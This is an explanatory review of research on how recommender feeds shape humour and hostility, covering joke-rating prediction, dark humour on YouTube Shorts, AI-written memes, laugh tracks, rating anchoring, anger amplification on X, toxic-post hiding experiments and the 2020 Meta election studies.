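Jester, a website built at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 1990s, recommended jokes without analysing their text. Visitors rated a set of jokes, and the software suggested others that people with similar ratings had enjoyed. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later used Jester's jokes in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* to compare several ways of predicting how many stars out of five a person would give a joke.

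| Prediction based on | Average error, in stars |
|---|---|
| The joke's average rating | 0.769 |
| The person's average rating | 0.746 |
| Both averages combined | 0.690 |
| The person's ratings of similar jokes | 0.680 |

The method in the last row counts two jokes as similar if the same people tend to like them, whatever the jokes are about. It was the most accurate method, but it beat the two averages combined by only 1.5%. Most of the improvement came from knowing how popular the joke was and how easily the person was amused, and very little came from knowing their particular sense of humour.

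Bielaniewicz and Kazienko (2023), in *From Generalized Laughter to Personalized Chuckles*, found a much larger benefit from personalisation. They trained software to predict whether a given person would find a text funny, and adding information about individual raters improved its accuracy score by up to about 35%. For one dataset, however, they kept only expressions that some raters had found funny and others had not, so giving everyone the same answer would always be wrong for someone. Including information about the rater mattered much more than the type of model, and part of the gain may again come from knowing who laughs easily.

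Predicting a joke's success from its words is harder. *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (Kuutila, Rantala and colleagues, 2024) analysed 139,718 posts from a Reddit forum for programming jokes. The words in a post explained only 10% of the variation in its score, which is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. *When Jokes Cross the Line* (Johns, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI models could tell from the transcripts of 1,211 YouTube Shorts which videos were humorous. The models were right between 50% and 58% of the time, and since about half the videos were humorous, random guessing would have done almost as well. The models did not have the pictures or the timing, which carry much of the humour in a short video, and some were small models that newer ones have overtaken.

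A feed has an easier task than these models because it can test a clip on a few thousand people first. But their reactions don't show why they laughed. Facebook's old ranking formula counted a "haha" the same whether people were laughing with the person in the video or at them.

### Dark humour on YouTube Shorts

The jokes a feed promotes depend on which reactions it counts, and dark humour draws mixed reactions. Johns and colleagues classed 402 of their videos as regular humour and 199 as dark humour, meaning jokes that draw on taboo, offensive or sensitive subjects. They used software to score 33,041 comments from the top 30 under each video. The median toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.137 for dark videos and 0.105 for regular ones. Comments on dark videos were also less positive on average, and the share that expressed anger was about twice as high. Yet dark videos tended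 to get more likes per view.

If this pattern holds more widely, a feed that rewards likes would favour dark jokes, while one that takes account of the mood of the comments might not. However, the differences in toxicity were small, and the software may have marked some comments as toxic because they joined in the joke.

Stand-up comedy may also explain some of the extra likes. More than half of the stand-up clips were dark, compared with about a quarter of the other funny videos. People who already follow a comedian may readily like that comedian's clips, whatever the jokes are about.

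The study can't show what YouTube's feed promotes, because Johns and colleagues found the videos by searching for well-known comedians, humour channels and topics such as politics and health. They kept only videos with at least 10,000 views. To find out what the feed promotes, researchers would need to use accounts to scroll through Shorts and record what appears, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok.

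### Memes from friends

For *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm*, Song, Jang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Instagram users in Korea who regularly exchanged memes by private message. Many believed that if they opened a friend's meme, watched it to the end or liked it, Instagram would show them more memes like it.

Interviewees didn't always mind when posts sent by friends changed their feeds. One woman who wanted to see more goats was pleased when they filled her feed after a friend began sending her goat videos. But when the memes were frightening or not to their taste, interviewees felt that a friend had spoiled their feed. Song and colleagues call this "algorithmic contagion". Eighteen of the 21 interviewees either scrolled past unwanted posts or pressed "Not Interested" on some of them, and many doubted that the button worked. Blocking the friend would have solved the problem, but it seemed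 rude.

Song and colleagues did not check these users' beliefs about Instagram against the app's records. People may notice goats more after a friend has mentioned them. Friends also tend to share tastes, so the same goat video could reach both independently. The researchers had asked volunteers in advance whether they thought private messages affected their feeds, which may have encouraged the volunteers to see a connection.

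If the interviewees are right, a feed can wrongly treat a meme as something a person likes when they watched it to the end only so that they could reply politely to the friend who sent it. Song and colleagues suggest letting users stop a conversation from affecting their recommendations, or giving less weight to what people watch in private messages.

### How comedians adapt

Comedians who post short videos have a reason to study their viewing figures. If a feed learns from skips in the first second or two, a joke with a forty-second set-up may lose most of its audience before the punchline. A comedian would do well to open with something striking, such as the burst pipe in a joke about drainage.

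Familiar formats also seem to increase engagement. Among 1,025 TikTok videos by prominent science creators, those that used humour, remixed other people's material or copied the app's popular storytelling templates consistently had more views, likes, shares and comments. This fits Mouritsen's finding that many TikTok videos reuse a sound or a dance move. But the results may not apply to comedians, and popular creators may use templates more often without being popular because of them.

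People can also tire of a joke template. In the programming forum, the word most strongly linked to low scores was "MRW", short for "my reaction when", which introduces a picture of someone crying or celebrating. Most of the words linked to high scores were the names of cartoonists and humour accounts, which the software had extracted from images of their work. A known author may help a joke more than a formula does, or forum members may have reposted jokes that had already succeeded elsewhere.

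This evidence shows what gets a response, but not how far comedians have changed their work to get one. One small clue is that the makers of the videos Johns and colleagues collected often added tags such as #viral and #fyp, which stands for TikTok's "For You" page and has no obvious use on YouTube. Video makers were shortening or padding their work to suit YouTube's measures as early as 2012, so it would be surprising if comedians had not adapted theirs too. Better evidence would come from comparing comedians' material before and after they began posting to feeds, or from asking them which jokes they have stopped writing.

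### Memes written by machines

Software can now write jokes as well as rank them. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) asked people to caption popular meme images with jokes about work, food or sport. Some worked alone and some had help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o also wrote captions by itself. Another 98 people rated 150 memes from each of the three groups for how funny, creative and shareable they were.

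On average, the memes that GPT-4o wrote alone were the funniest. People who had help from the model came up with more ideas, but the memes they chose to make were no better than those of people who worked without it. GPT-4o's advantage came mainly from jokes about work, and the differences for food and sport were too small to rule out chance.

People made most of the four funniest memes, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that humans can still be wittier, but four memes out of 450 is very little evidence. The human entrants were paid online participants with five minutes to come up with ideas for each image, so professional comedians might have done much better. On the other hand, GPT-4o is far behind the models available at the end of 2026.

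The average quality of memes may matter less in a feed than how many there are, because the feed tests many on real users and gives most of its space to the few that do well. Participants came up with about six captions per image, while the researchers could ask GPT-4o for 20 at a time. If an account posts thousands of machine-made jokes, the feed can pick out the ones that work, even if most are dull.

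Meta took this further in September 2025 when it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. In such a feed, one company supplies both the software that makes the clips and the software that ranks them, so it could in principle adjust a joke in response to skips and likes. Comedians also adjust their jokes to the audience, but they might drop one that seems cruel even if it gets laughs, and nothing in training on engagement alone would lead software to do the same.

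### Laughter from other people

Television producers added recorded laughter to comedies for decades, which gave psychologists a way to study how other people's reactions affect how funny a joke seems. In *Canned Emotions* (2017), Baranowski, Teichmann and Hecht showed 30 students clips from comedies, frightening films and neutral scenes, with bursts of recorded laughter, recorded screams or no added sound. Laughter made the clips more amusing overall but had no measurable effect on the comedies.

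Live laughter had a larger effect. In a second experiment, two trained students posed as participants, sat on either side of the viewer and laughed on cue. This raised amusement at the comedies by 0.63 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

Earlier experiments on recorded laughter gave mixed results, perhaps partly because some used laughter of doubtful quality. Lieberman and colleagues (2009) avoided that problem by using professionally made laugh tracks on four episodes of the 1960s American comedy *The Andy Griffith Show*. According to Baranowski and colleagues, the laughter made no difference to three episodes and harmed the fourth, which stood out as especially funny.

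Weak jokes may gain more from added laughter. Neuroscience News' *Canned laughter works and makes ‘dad jokes’ funny* describes a University College London study in which one group rated 40 groan-worthy jokes from one to seven. Scimex reports that a second group, of 48 neurotypical and 24 autistic adults, heard the same jokes with laughter added and rated them higher. Some of the difference may reflect who was in each group. But everyone in the second group heard both spontaneous and posed laughter, and the spontaneous kind raised ratings more.

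In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025) played jokes to 41 people and followed each one with a three-second video of someone either laughing or keeping a neutral face. Laughter raised the joke's rating by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and it had about the same effect when listeners were trying to keep a straight face.

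In another of their experiments, people searched a picture for hidden objects while they listened, and their ratings of the jokes fell by 0.40. They always did this task last, so they may have been tired of jokes by then. Still, the result suggests that half-watching a feed could lower a joke's rating as much as somebody else's laughter raises it.

Hearing other people's opinions can have a much larger effect. Baranowski and colleagues had 20 people rate clips aloud after three confederates had given their ratings. When the confederates called a funny comedy clip unfunny, or an unfunny one funny, participants' ratings differed from those of earlier viewers by about two points on a scale from 0 to 8. However, anyone who disagreed with the confederates had to do so in front of them, so some participants may have given ratings they didn't believe.

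There also seems to be a limit to what people will believe. Science News' *Feedback matters for getting the joke* describes an experiment by David Wimer and Bernard Beins, who told students what others had supposedly thought of some jokes. Students went along with claims that the jokes were "very funny" or "not funny". They ignored claims that the same jokes were "hysterically funny" or "horribly unfunny" and rated them as moderately funny, as did students who were told nothing about others' opinions.

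### Predicted ratings and like counts

A recommender system can also influence people's opinions by showing them the rating it predicts they will give. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), an earlier paper by Adomavicius and his co-authors, tested this with television programmes and then with jokes.

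In the first experiment, all participants watched the same sitcom episode. The researchers told some that the system predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of five, and told others 4.5. They had made up both numbers. People who saw the low number before watching gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, and those who saw the high one gave it 3.48. When the researchers described the system as an early version still in testing, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, which could have been due to chance.

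The anchoring effect was about as strong when people saw the number only after the episode had finished. By then the number could not change how much they had laughed, so it must have changed either how they remembered the episode or how they chose their rating. Anchoring is therefore weaker evidence of a change in amusement than it first appears.

In the joke experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes, and software used these ratings to predict how they would rate 40 more. The software showed its prediction with each new joke, but the researchers had secretly raised or lowered 30 of the predictions by up to 1.5 stars. On average, each extra star in the displayed prediction raised the person's own rating by about 0.35 stars.

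A system that learns from such ratings is partly learning from its own errors, but those errors won't necessarily grow. Suppose the software overrates a joke by one star, displays that prediction, and then adopts the average rating it gets back as its new prediction. The error falls from 1 star to 0.35, then to 0.12, then to 0.04. Anchoring of this size slows the correction but doesn't prevent it. Kalimeris and colleagues got a runaway feedback loop because they assumed that people's tastes also change.

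Adomavicius and colleagues later tried seven ways of displaying a prediction, including numbers, stars, bars and a thumbs up or down. They raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by the same amount. The resulting gap in people's own ratings ranged from 0.45 stars with the thumbs to 0.80 with precise numbers. In Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020), co-author Jesse Bockstedt said that a precise number makes the bias stronger. The results for these altered predictions only partly support this, since numbers influenced people more than graphics did, but a precise number had no clearly greater effect than a vague one.

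The big social media feeds don't display predicted ratings. They are closer to plain lists of top recommendations, which experiments in 2016 suggested may reduce or even eliminate the bias. But feeds do display other people's reactions. In an online experiment with 258 people, participants found a brand's meme on Twitter funnier when it had many replies, retweets and likes. This is the closest of these experiments to an ordinary feed, though signs of approval can help an advertiser's meme more than a friend's joke.

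Even one like can affect what people do. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) describes a field experiment on the Chinese app WeChat that covered 82 ads and more than 5.5 million ad views. Like and click rates were nearly one percentage point higher for ads that displayed a single like than for ads that displayed none. The experiment didn't measure whether people enjoyed the ads. If jokes work the same way, an early like could help one of two equally good jokes get more likes than the other, and the feed would treat the difference in likes as a difference in quality.

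### Jokes that make contempt seem normal

Some people worry that audiences may come to accept contempt because it is presented as comedy. Hostility itself does not seem to make jokes funnier. In *Neural Correlates of Hostile Jokes*, a brain-scanning study, 25 people rated hostile jokes 2.74 out of 4 on average and other jokes 2.81. The difference was well within chance, although a study this small could have missed a slight preference either way.

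A review by Ford and others, which Kuutila and colleagues summarise, supports the idea that jokes disparaging a group can foster prejudice against it. The reviewers think these jokes mainly make people feel freer to express prejudice they already hold. A sexist joke may have little effect on a listener without sexist views, but encourage one who holds them to show them. This is a particular problem in a personalised feed, which will tend to send disparaging jokes to the people who respond to them most, some of whom may be the most ready to take the jokes as permission.

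Likes may add to a joke's influence. Medical Xpress (2018) reports an experiment by Emily Read of the Australian National University, in which American Democrats and Republicans saw a meme with a prejudiced message about Muslim immigrants. Whether they thought the message was true depended on how many people had liked it and who those people were. So a crowd's approval can make a prejudiced joke more believable, at least briefly. The experiment doesn't show whether a year of such memes would change what people regard as acceptable.

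### How to test for a change in taste

To find out whether feeds change people's sense of humour, researchers would have to measure it outside the feed. They could ask volunteers to rate a few dozen unfamiliar clips, including some pranks, without showing likes, comments or predicted ratings. They could also check some volunteers' ratings with facial sensors, since Mitschke and colleagues found that people smile more at jokes they rate as funnier.

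The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of three feeds for six months. One group would keep its usual feed, another would get far fewer pranks, and a third would get as much comedy as before, but chosen for variety. Reducing pranks has an ethical advantage over adding them because it doesn't expose anyone to more cruelty. Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity worked in a similar way.

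At the end, all the volunteers would rate a new set of clips. The platform would then have to delete what it had learned about them, because otherwise it would keep using their old records to show them different jokes. Three months later, the volunteers would rate a third set.

If the groups rated the new pranks alike after six months, the feeds would have changed what people saw but not what they found funny. If the groups differed then but not three months later, the cause would probably be familiarity or boredom. A lasting difference would be good evidence that preferences had shifted.

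The experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, by the usual statistical standard, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 / d²

An experiment with 40 people per group could detect an effect as large as that of live laughter on comedies. But a change in taste might easily be as small as 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 1,570 people per group, or 4,710 in all. University laboratories would struggle to run an experiment of that size, but a large platform would not, given that Facebook's nudity experiment was many times larger.

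To test Russell's argument, the researchers would also have to identify, before the experiment began, the kind of comedy that brings the platform the most engagement over time. If people on the usual feed moved towards that kind of comedy regardless of what they had liked at the start, the result would support Russell. If they moved further towards what they already liked, the result would better fit the model by Kalimeris and colleagues.

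## Do feeds favour anger and hostility?

Anger in feeds is easier to study than humour, because researchers can compare the posts at the top of a person's ranked feed with those the same person would have seen in chronological order. If the ranked posts are angrier, the person's choice of accounts to follow can't fully explain the difference. But some people like angry posts and would have chosen them anyway, so it also helps to ask them whether they want the posts they are shown.

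### Twitter's ranking against time order

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did both in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while a cover hid the page. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

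Participants then read the tweets from both lists, shuffled together. For each one, they judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side and whether it had changed their opinion of either side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick out the most striking results afterwards.

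| Measure | Ranked feed compared with time order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers want tweets like this | +0.06 |
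| Readers want tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Ranked tweets also expressed more sadness and anxiety, but these increases were about half as large as the increase in anger. The researchers found a similar pattern when the AI model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets. They had expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep the feeds people come back to. Instead, readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Twitter's ranking seems to have favoured tweets that stirred up emotion, especially anger.

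Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the ranked political tweets less, although Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Some participants may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they enjoy a political fight, so their answers may understate how much they liked the ranked tweets. Participants also gave their opinions of each political side straight after reading a tweet, so the study doesn't show whether any dislike of a side lasted. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked for longer-term changes in political opinion.

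Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and X has since replaced the ranking system studied. The study could also understate the effect of ranking. If users have learned to write the tweets that ranking promotes, the time-ordered feed will contain more of those tweets too. People also find accounts to follow through the ranked feed, and those accounts' tweets then appear in the time-ordered feed.

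### A feed built from what people asked for

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides. But almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and there were fewer tweets from that side. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not clearly differ between the two feeds.

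This is a problem for anyone hoping to make feeds less hostile by asking people what they want, because some people want hostility aimed at the other side. But a small change made the feed much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Tweets could get only three scores, so many tied, and the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This rule never overrides a stated preference. The researchers chose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and nobody used the new feed. A platform choosing from thousands might find polite posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

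### The values that X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with what people say they care about. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. Participants described their values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of 19, which includes caring, tradition and personal security. A browser extension collected their "For You" feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed.

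A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated amplification, meaning how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the "For You" feed. They did not include posts from accounts the user didn't follow. X promoted posts about following rules, the security of society and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people.

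Next they ranked the 19 values by how much each participant cared about them, and again by how much X promoted them. They measured how well the two orders agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. This can be roughly converted into the chance that, for any two values picked at random, the one a person cares about more is also the one that appears or rises more.

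| Comparison with people's own values | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.302 | 60% |
| Values X promotes, all users | −0.150 | 45% |
| Values X promotes, Democrats | −0.229 | 42% |
| Values X promotes, Republicans | −0.041 | 49% |

If there were no connection, half the pairs would be in the same order. A correlation of −0.15 therefore means that X's choices lean slightly against people's values, with many exceptions. For Republicans, they hardly lean at all. The overall average is small, but the sample was large enough to establish that it is below zero. In a second study, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans.

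The researchers appear to have compared everyone with a single list of promoted values, estimated from the whole sample. If so, the result doesn't show that X identifies what each person dislikes and shows it to them. A feed that promoted tradition and rule-following to everybody would produce similar figures, since Democrats tend to rank those values lower. Values also don't measure anger directly, because a post about tradition, such as a recipe, needn't be angry. The study's relevance to hostility depends on its explanation for the mismatch, which concerns replies.

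### When a reply counts as interest

The posts people liked or reposted tended to fit their values. The correlation for likes was 0.254 among Democrats and 0.222 among Republicans, and it was higher for reposts. For replies, it was −0.070 among Democrats and 0.056 among Republicans. Epstein and colleagues think people often reply to posts to object to them.

Suppose someone posts a cruel prank on X and the prank viewer, who likes the silly kind, replies that it's disgusting. X's software records the reply and raises its estimate of how likely the viewer is to reply to similar posts. This raises the ranking score of the next cruel prank, and the viewer objects to that one too. The formula doesn't factor in what the reply would say, which is how the provocation in the earlier example could outrank the joke.

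Under the 2023 weights, a 2% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 54% chance of a like. Under the August 2026 weights, it would add as much as a 20% chance of a like, unless the post came from a mutual follow. Replies can therefore have a large influence on scores, even though they made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded.

The small share of replies also weakens the evidence. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies, by 149 people, on posts they had labelled for values. If the 6.8% refers to these interactions, about 65 were replies, which is very few for comparing two parties. The researchers say their findings are consistent with a loop of angry replies, but that further work must test whether the replies cause the mismatch. Stanford HAI's press account, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that people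 are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study found the opposite for likes and reposts.

After the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the loop. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest reason people saw "ragebait", posts designed to provoke them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said the company had known that angry replies led to more of the same. X had therefore given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" the month before, and he said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. In the published weights, such a reply counts only four times as much as an ordinary one. Bier gave no data and did not explain how X measured ragebait. Still, an executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product, even one he says he has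 fixed.

The loop also affects people who write posts. An author who gets two replies to a mild remark and two hundred to an insulting one learns that insults draw more replies, even if the people replying are displeased. X's labels for posts that push people to reply suggest that authors had been doing this often enough to concern the company. It is harder to say how much angrier this has made public writing, because nobody can see what the same authors would have written for a different feed.

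### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

A feed trained on engagement should promote hostile posts only if they increase engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether they do by removing such posts. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 American users, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension scored the text of every post, comment and reply from 0 to 1. The score estimates the share of people who would call the text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion.

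For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw. Then, for about half of the users, chosen at random, it began to hide everything with a toxicity score above 0.3, without telling them. It removed about 7% of what the platforms tried to show these users and lowered the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%. The hidden material left no gaps in the feed, so few users would have noticed. The platforms could not detect the hiding and kept offering as much toxic material as before.

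| Change when toxic posts were hidden | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | −9.2% | no clear change | −6.8% |
| Ads seen | −27% | −6% | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | not reported |

These changes are small in minutes. Facebook users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on the site, and YouTube users spent 0.6 fewer. Facebook users must have been scrolling less, because the number of posts and comments the site offered them, including the hidden ones, fell by 23%. The drop in time therefore can't be explained simply by hidden posts leaving less to read. Twitter had almost twice Facebook's average toxicity, and people opened it 1.4 fewer times a day, but the estimate of time spent there was too imprecise to show whether it had changed.

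Users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, chiefly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. This made up for most of the lost time. Some may have been looking for an argument and others just filling time.

The experiment shows that toxic posts hold attention, which gives platforms a reason to promote them. It doesn't show that the three platforms' feeds promoted them, because the extension hid toxic posts regardless of how they reached people, including comments under posts that people had chosen to open. As evidence that feeds promote toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research from the 2020 US election, in which ranking on Facebook and Instagram increased both engagement and exposure to uncivil content, and similar results from a TikTok-like app in India. It is also uncertain how much engagement a company would lose by promoting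 less hostility. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others that moved hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds instead of hiding them, and people liked and shared as much as before.

The fall in the toxicity of users' own posts suggests that people pick up the tone of what they read. Part of the fall may occur simply because people who see fewer insults have fewer to answer. Other experiments have not found the same effect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, in which filtering made offensive content less visible but did not change how users behaved. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), another large experiment, toxic material made up a smaller proportion of what some users saw, but not of what they shared, except among the fifth of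 users who had seen the most toxic material beforehand. Whether hostility spreads between users may depend on the app and on who is reading.

### Whether people were better off without it

People who spend less time on a feed after insults are removed might have enjoyed the insults, or they might have been reading them against their better judgement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues investigated this in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, though they earned nothing extra for doing so. The researchers attributed this to curiosity.

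The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a future task. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more if the posts were hateful. Profanity made no difference to the amount, and people found a post with profanity more entertaining than a cleaner version. A toxicity score puts hateful and profane posts in one category, so it will rate a comedian who swears much like a bigot. In ProMarket, one of the researchers warned against using changes in engagement to judge whether people are better off.

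In an experiment reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suggest that people also learn from a friend's hostile post what their friends are arguing about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit. Among the hidden political posts with an identifiable side, most came from the reader's own.

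This result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. In earlier experiments, people who gave up Facebook for some weeks felt slightly better, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. It would be surprising if removing only the rude posts harmed people more than quitting the whole site helped them. But the loneliness explanation fits with Milli and colleagues' finding that people don't object to attacks on the other side. Some posts that software scores as toxic are friends complaining together about a common enemy, and readers may miss their company.

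### Joyful videos on YouTube Shorts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns written posts, and the studies of ranking are mostly about politics on Twitter. Video feeds may work differently. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) used automated browsers to open several thousand short videos and scroll through the next 50 recommendations after each, collecting 685,842 videos. The starting videos covered the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, Taiwan's 2024 election and general subjects. GPT-4o classified the tone of each video as joyful, sad, angry, fearful or neutral.

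The South China Sea videos were mostly neutral or angry at first. By the first recommendation, joy had risen sharply and anger had fallen, and this continued further down the feed. The election videos started less angry but moved in the same direction. The general videos were mainly joyful or neutral throughout. Whether the browser watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds made little difference to the subject matter, because YouTube dropped the political subject almost at once and moved on to entertainment. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, found that this kind of shift came sooner on Shorts than with YouTube's longer videos.

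So anger fell because political videos dropped out of the recommendations. The study could not have detected whether a viewer who kept watching politics would have been shown the angriest political videos. Each browser started with no account or viewing history, so YouTube had no past behaviour to learn from. GPT-4o also judged tone from titles and transcripts rather than audio, and in tests on standard text collections it identified the right emotion only about two-thirds of the time. Even so, YouTube tended to steer viewers with no history towards cheerful videos, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any feed trained on engagement will move towards outrage if left alone.

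Cheerful videos also do well. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Engagement-Driving Features in Vaping-Related TikTok Videos*, funny or silly videos about vaping had 1.61 times the engagement of others. *Factors Driving Citizen Engagement With Government TikTok Accounts During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that longer videos with positive titles got more likes and comments than those with negative ones. Neither study examined what TikTok recommended, and few people visit a government account to argue. But a feed that rewards likes would tend to promote these videos, just as a feed that rewards replies would tend to promote quarrels. Differences between apps may depend largely on what people can easily do on them. Replying is easy on X, while most people on a video app only watch or swipe.

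### Changing the weight on replies

X could test the reply explanation directly by setting the weight on predicted replies to zero for a random group of users, leaving everything else alone, and comparing the tone of their feeds with that of other users' feeds. If angry replies are the main cause, the first group's feeds should become calmer, especially for people who argue a lot. If feeds became just as calm for people who never reply, the personal loop that Epstein and colleagues describe could not be the main reason, and posts might instead be rising because of how other people respond to them. If nothing changed, the most likely cause would be some other signal, such as the time people spend looking at a post that annoys them.

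Researchers outside the companies can do some of this with browser extensions. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built one that can reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned people to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. A desktop extension can't reach the phone apps where people watch most short videos, so a study of TikTok or Reels would need the companies' cooperation. Such a study should label the pictures and voices as well as the words. It should also ask people which posts they wanted, as Milli and colleagues did, because the remedy for an angry feed depends on whether people want it.

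The effect of feeds on authors is harder to study. Someone who writes for a million readers won't change their style because the ranking has changed for a few thousand of them. To find out whether feeds make public writing angrier, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as everyone who posts in one language, and keep the change in place long enough for authors to notice which posts had stopped getting replies.

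## Do feeds change people or only what they see?

Someone can scroll past angry posts for months without changing their opinions, or they can pick up new opinions and keep them after deleting the app. Russell's argument depends on something like the second outcome. The studies of preference shift don't show that this happens to real people, because their simulated users changed according to a rule the researchers had given them. The experiments on jokes lasted only an hour or two, which is too short to show a lasting change. The best-known experiments that follow real users for weeks concern politics, perhaps because pollsters already have good questions about it.

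### Why feed and user are hard to separate

We can't tell from the prank viewer's record whether the feed created the viewer's taste or the viewer already had it. Even a click on a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation changed what someone looked at. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended winter hat. Studies that count such clicks credit recommenders with roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation only made it quicker to find.

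*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can break the feedback loop between a feed and its user by making people watch a particular video. This shows how the video affects people on average, but most people would never have chosen it, and those who would may react differently.

A good test therefore assigns feeds at random, lets people choose freely within them and lasts long enough for small effects to add up. It also measures opinions or tastes outside the feed, as the proposed test of humour does.

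### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) met most of these conditions. The researchers gave a random group of users chronological feeds and left the rest with the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December 2020, around the US presidential election, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

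People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that Meta's ranking pushed down sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, so switching it off removed that protection. Yet after three months, people with chronological feeds did not differ significantly from those with ranked feeds in political knowledge, polarisation on the issues, or feelings about the other party.

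Two related experiments had similar results. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. They saw far less political news, and there were signs that they knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change. In the other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), researchers cut what people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. None of the eight attitude measures chosen in advance changed detectably.

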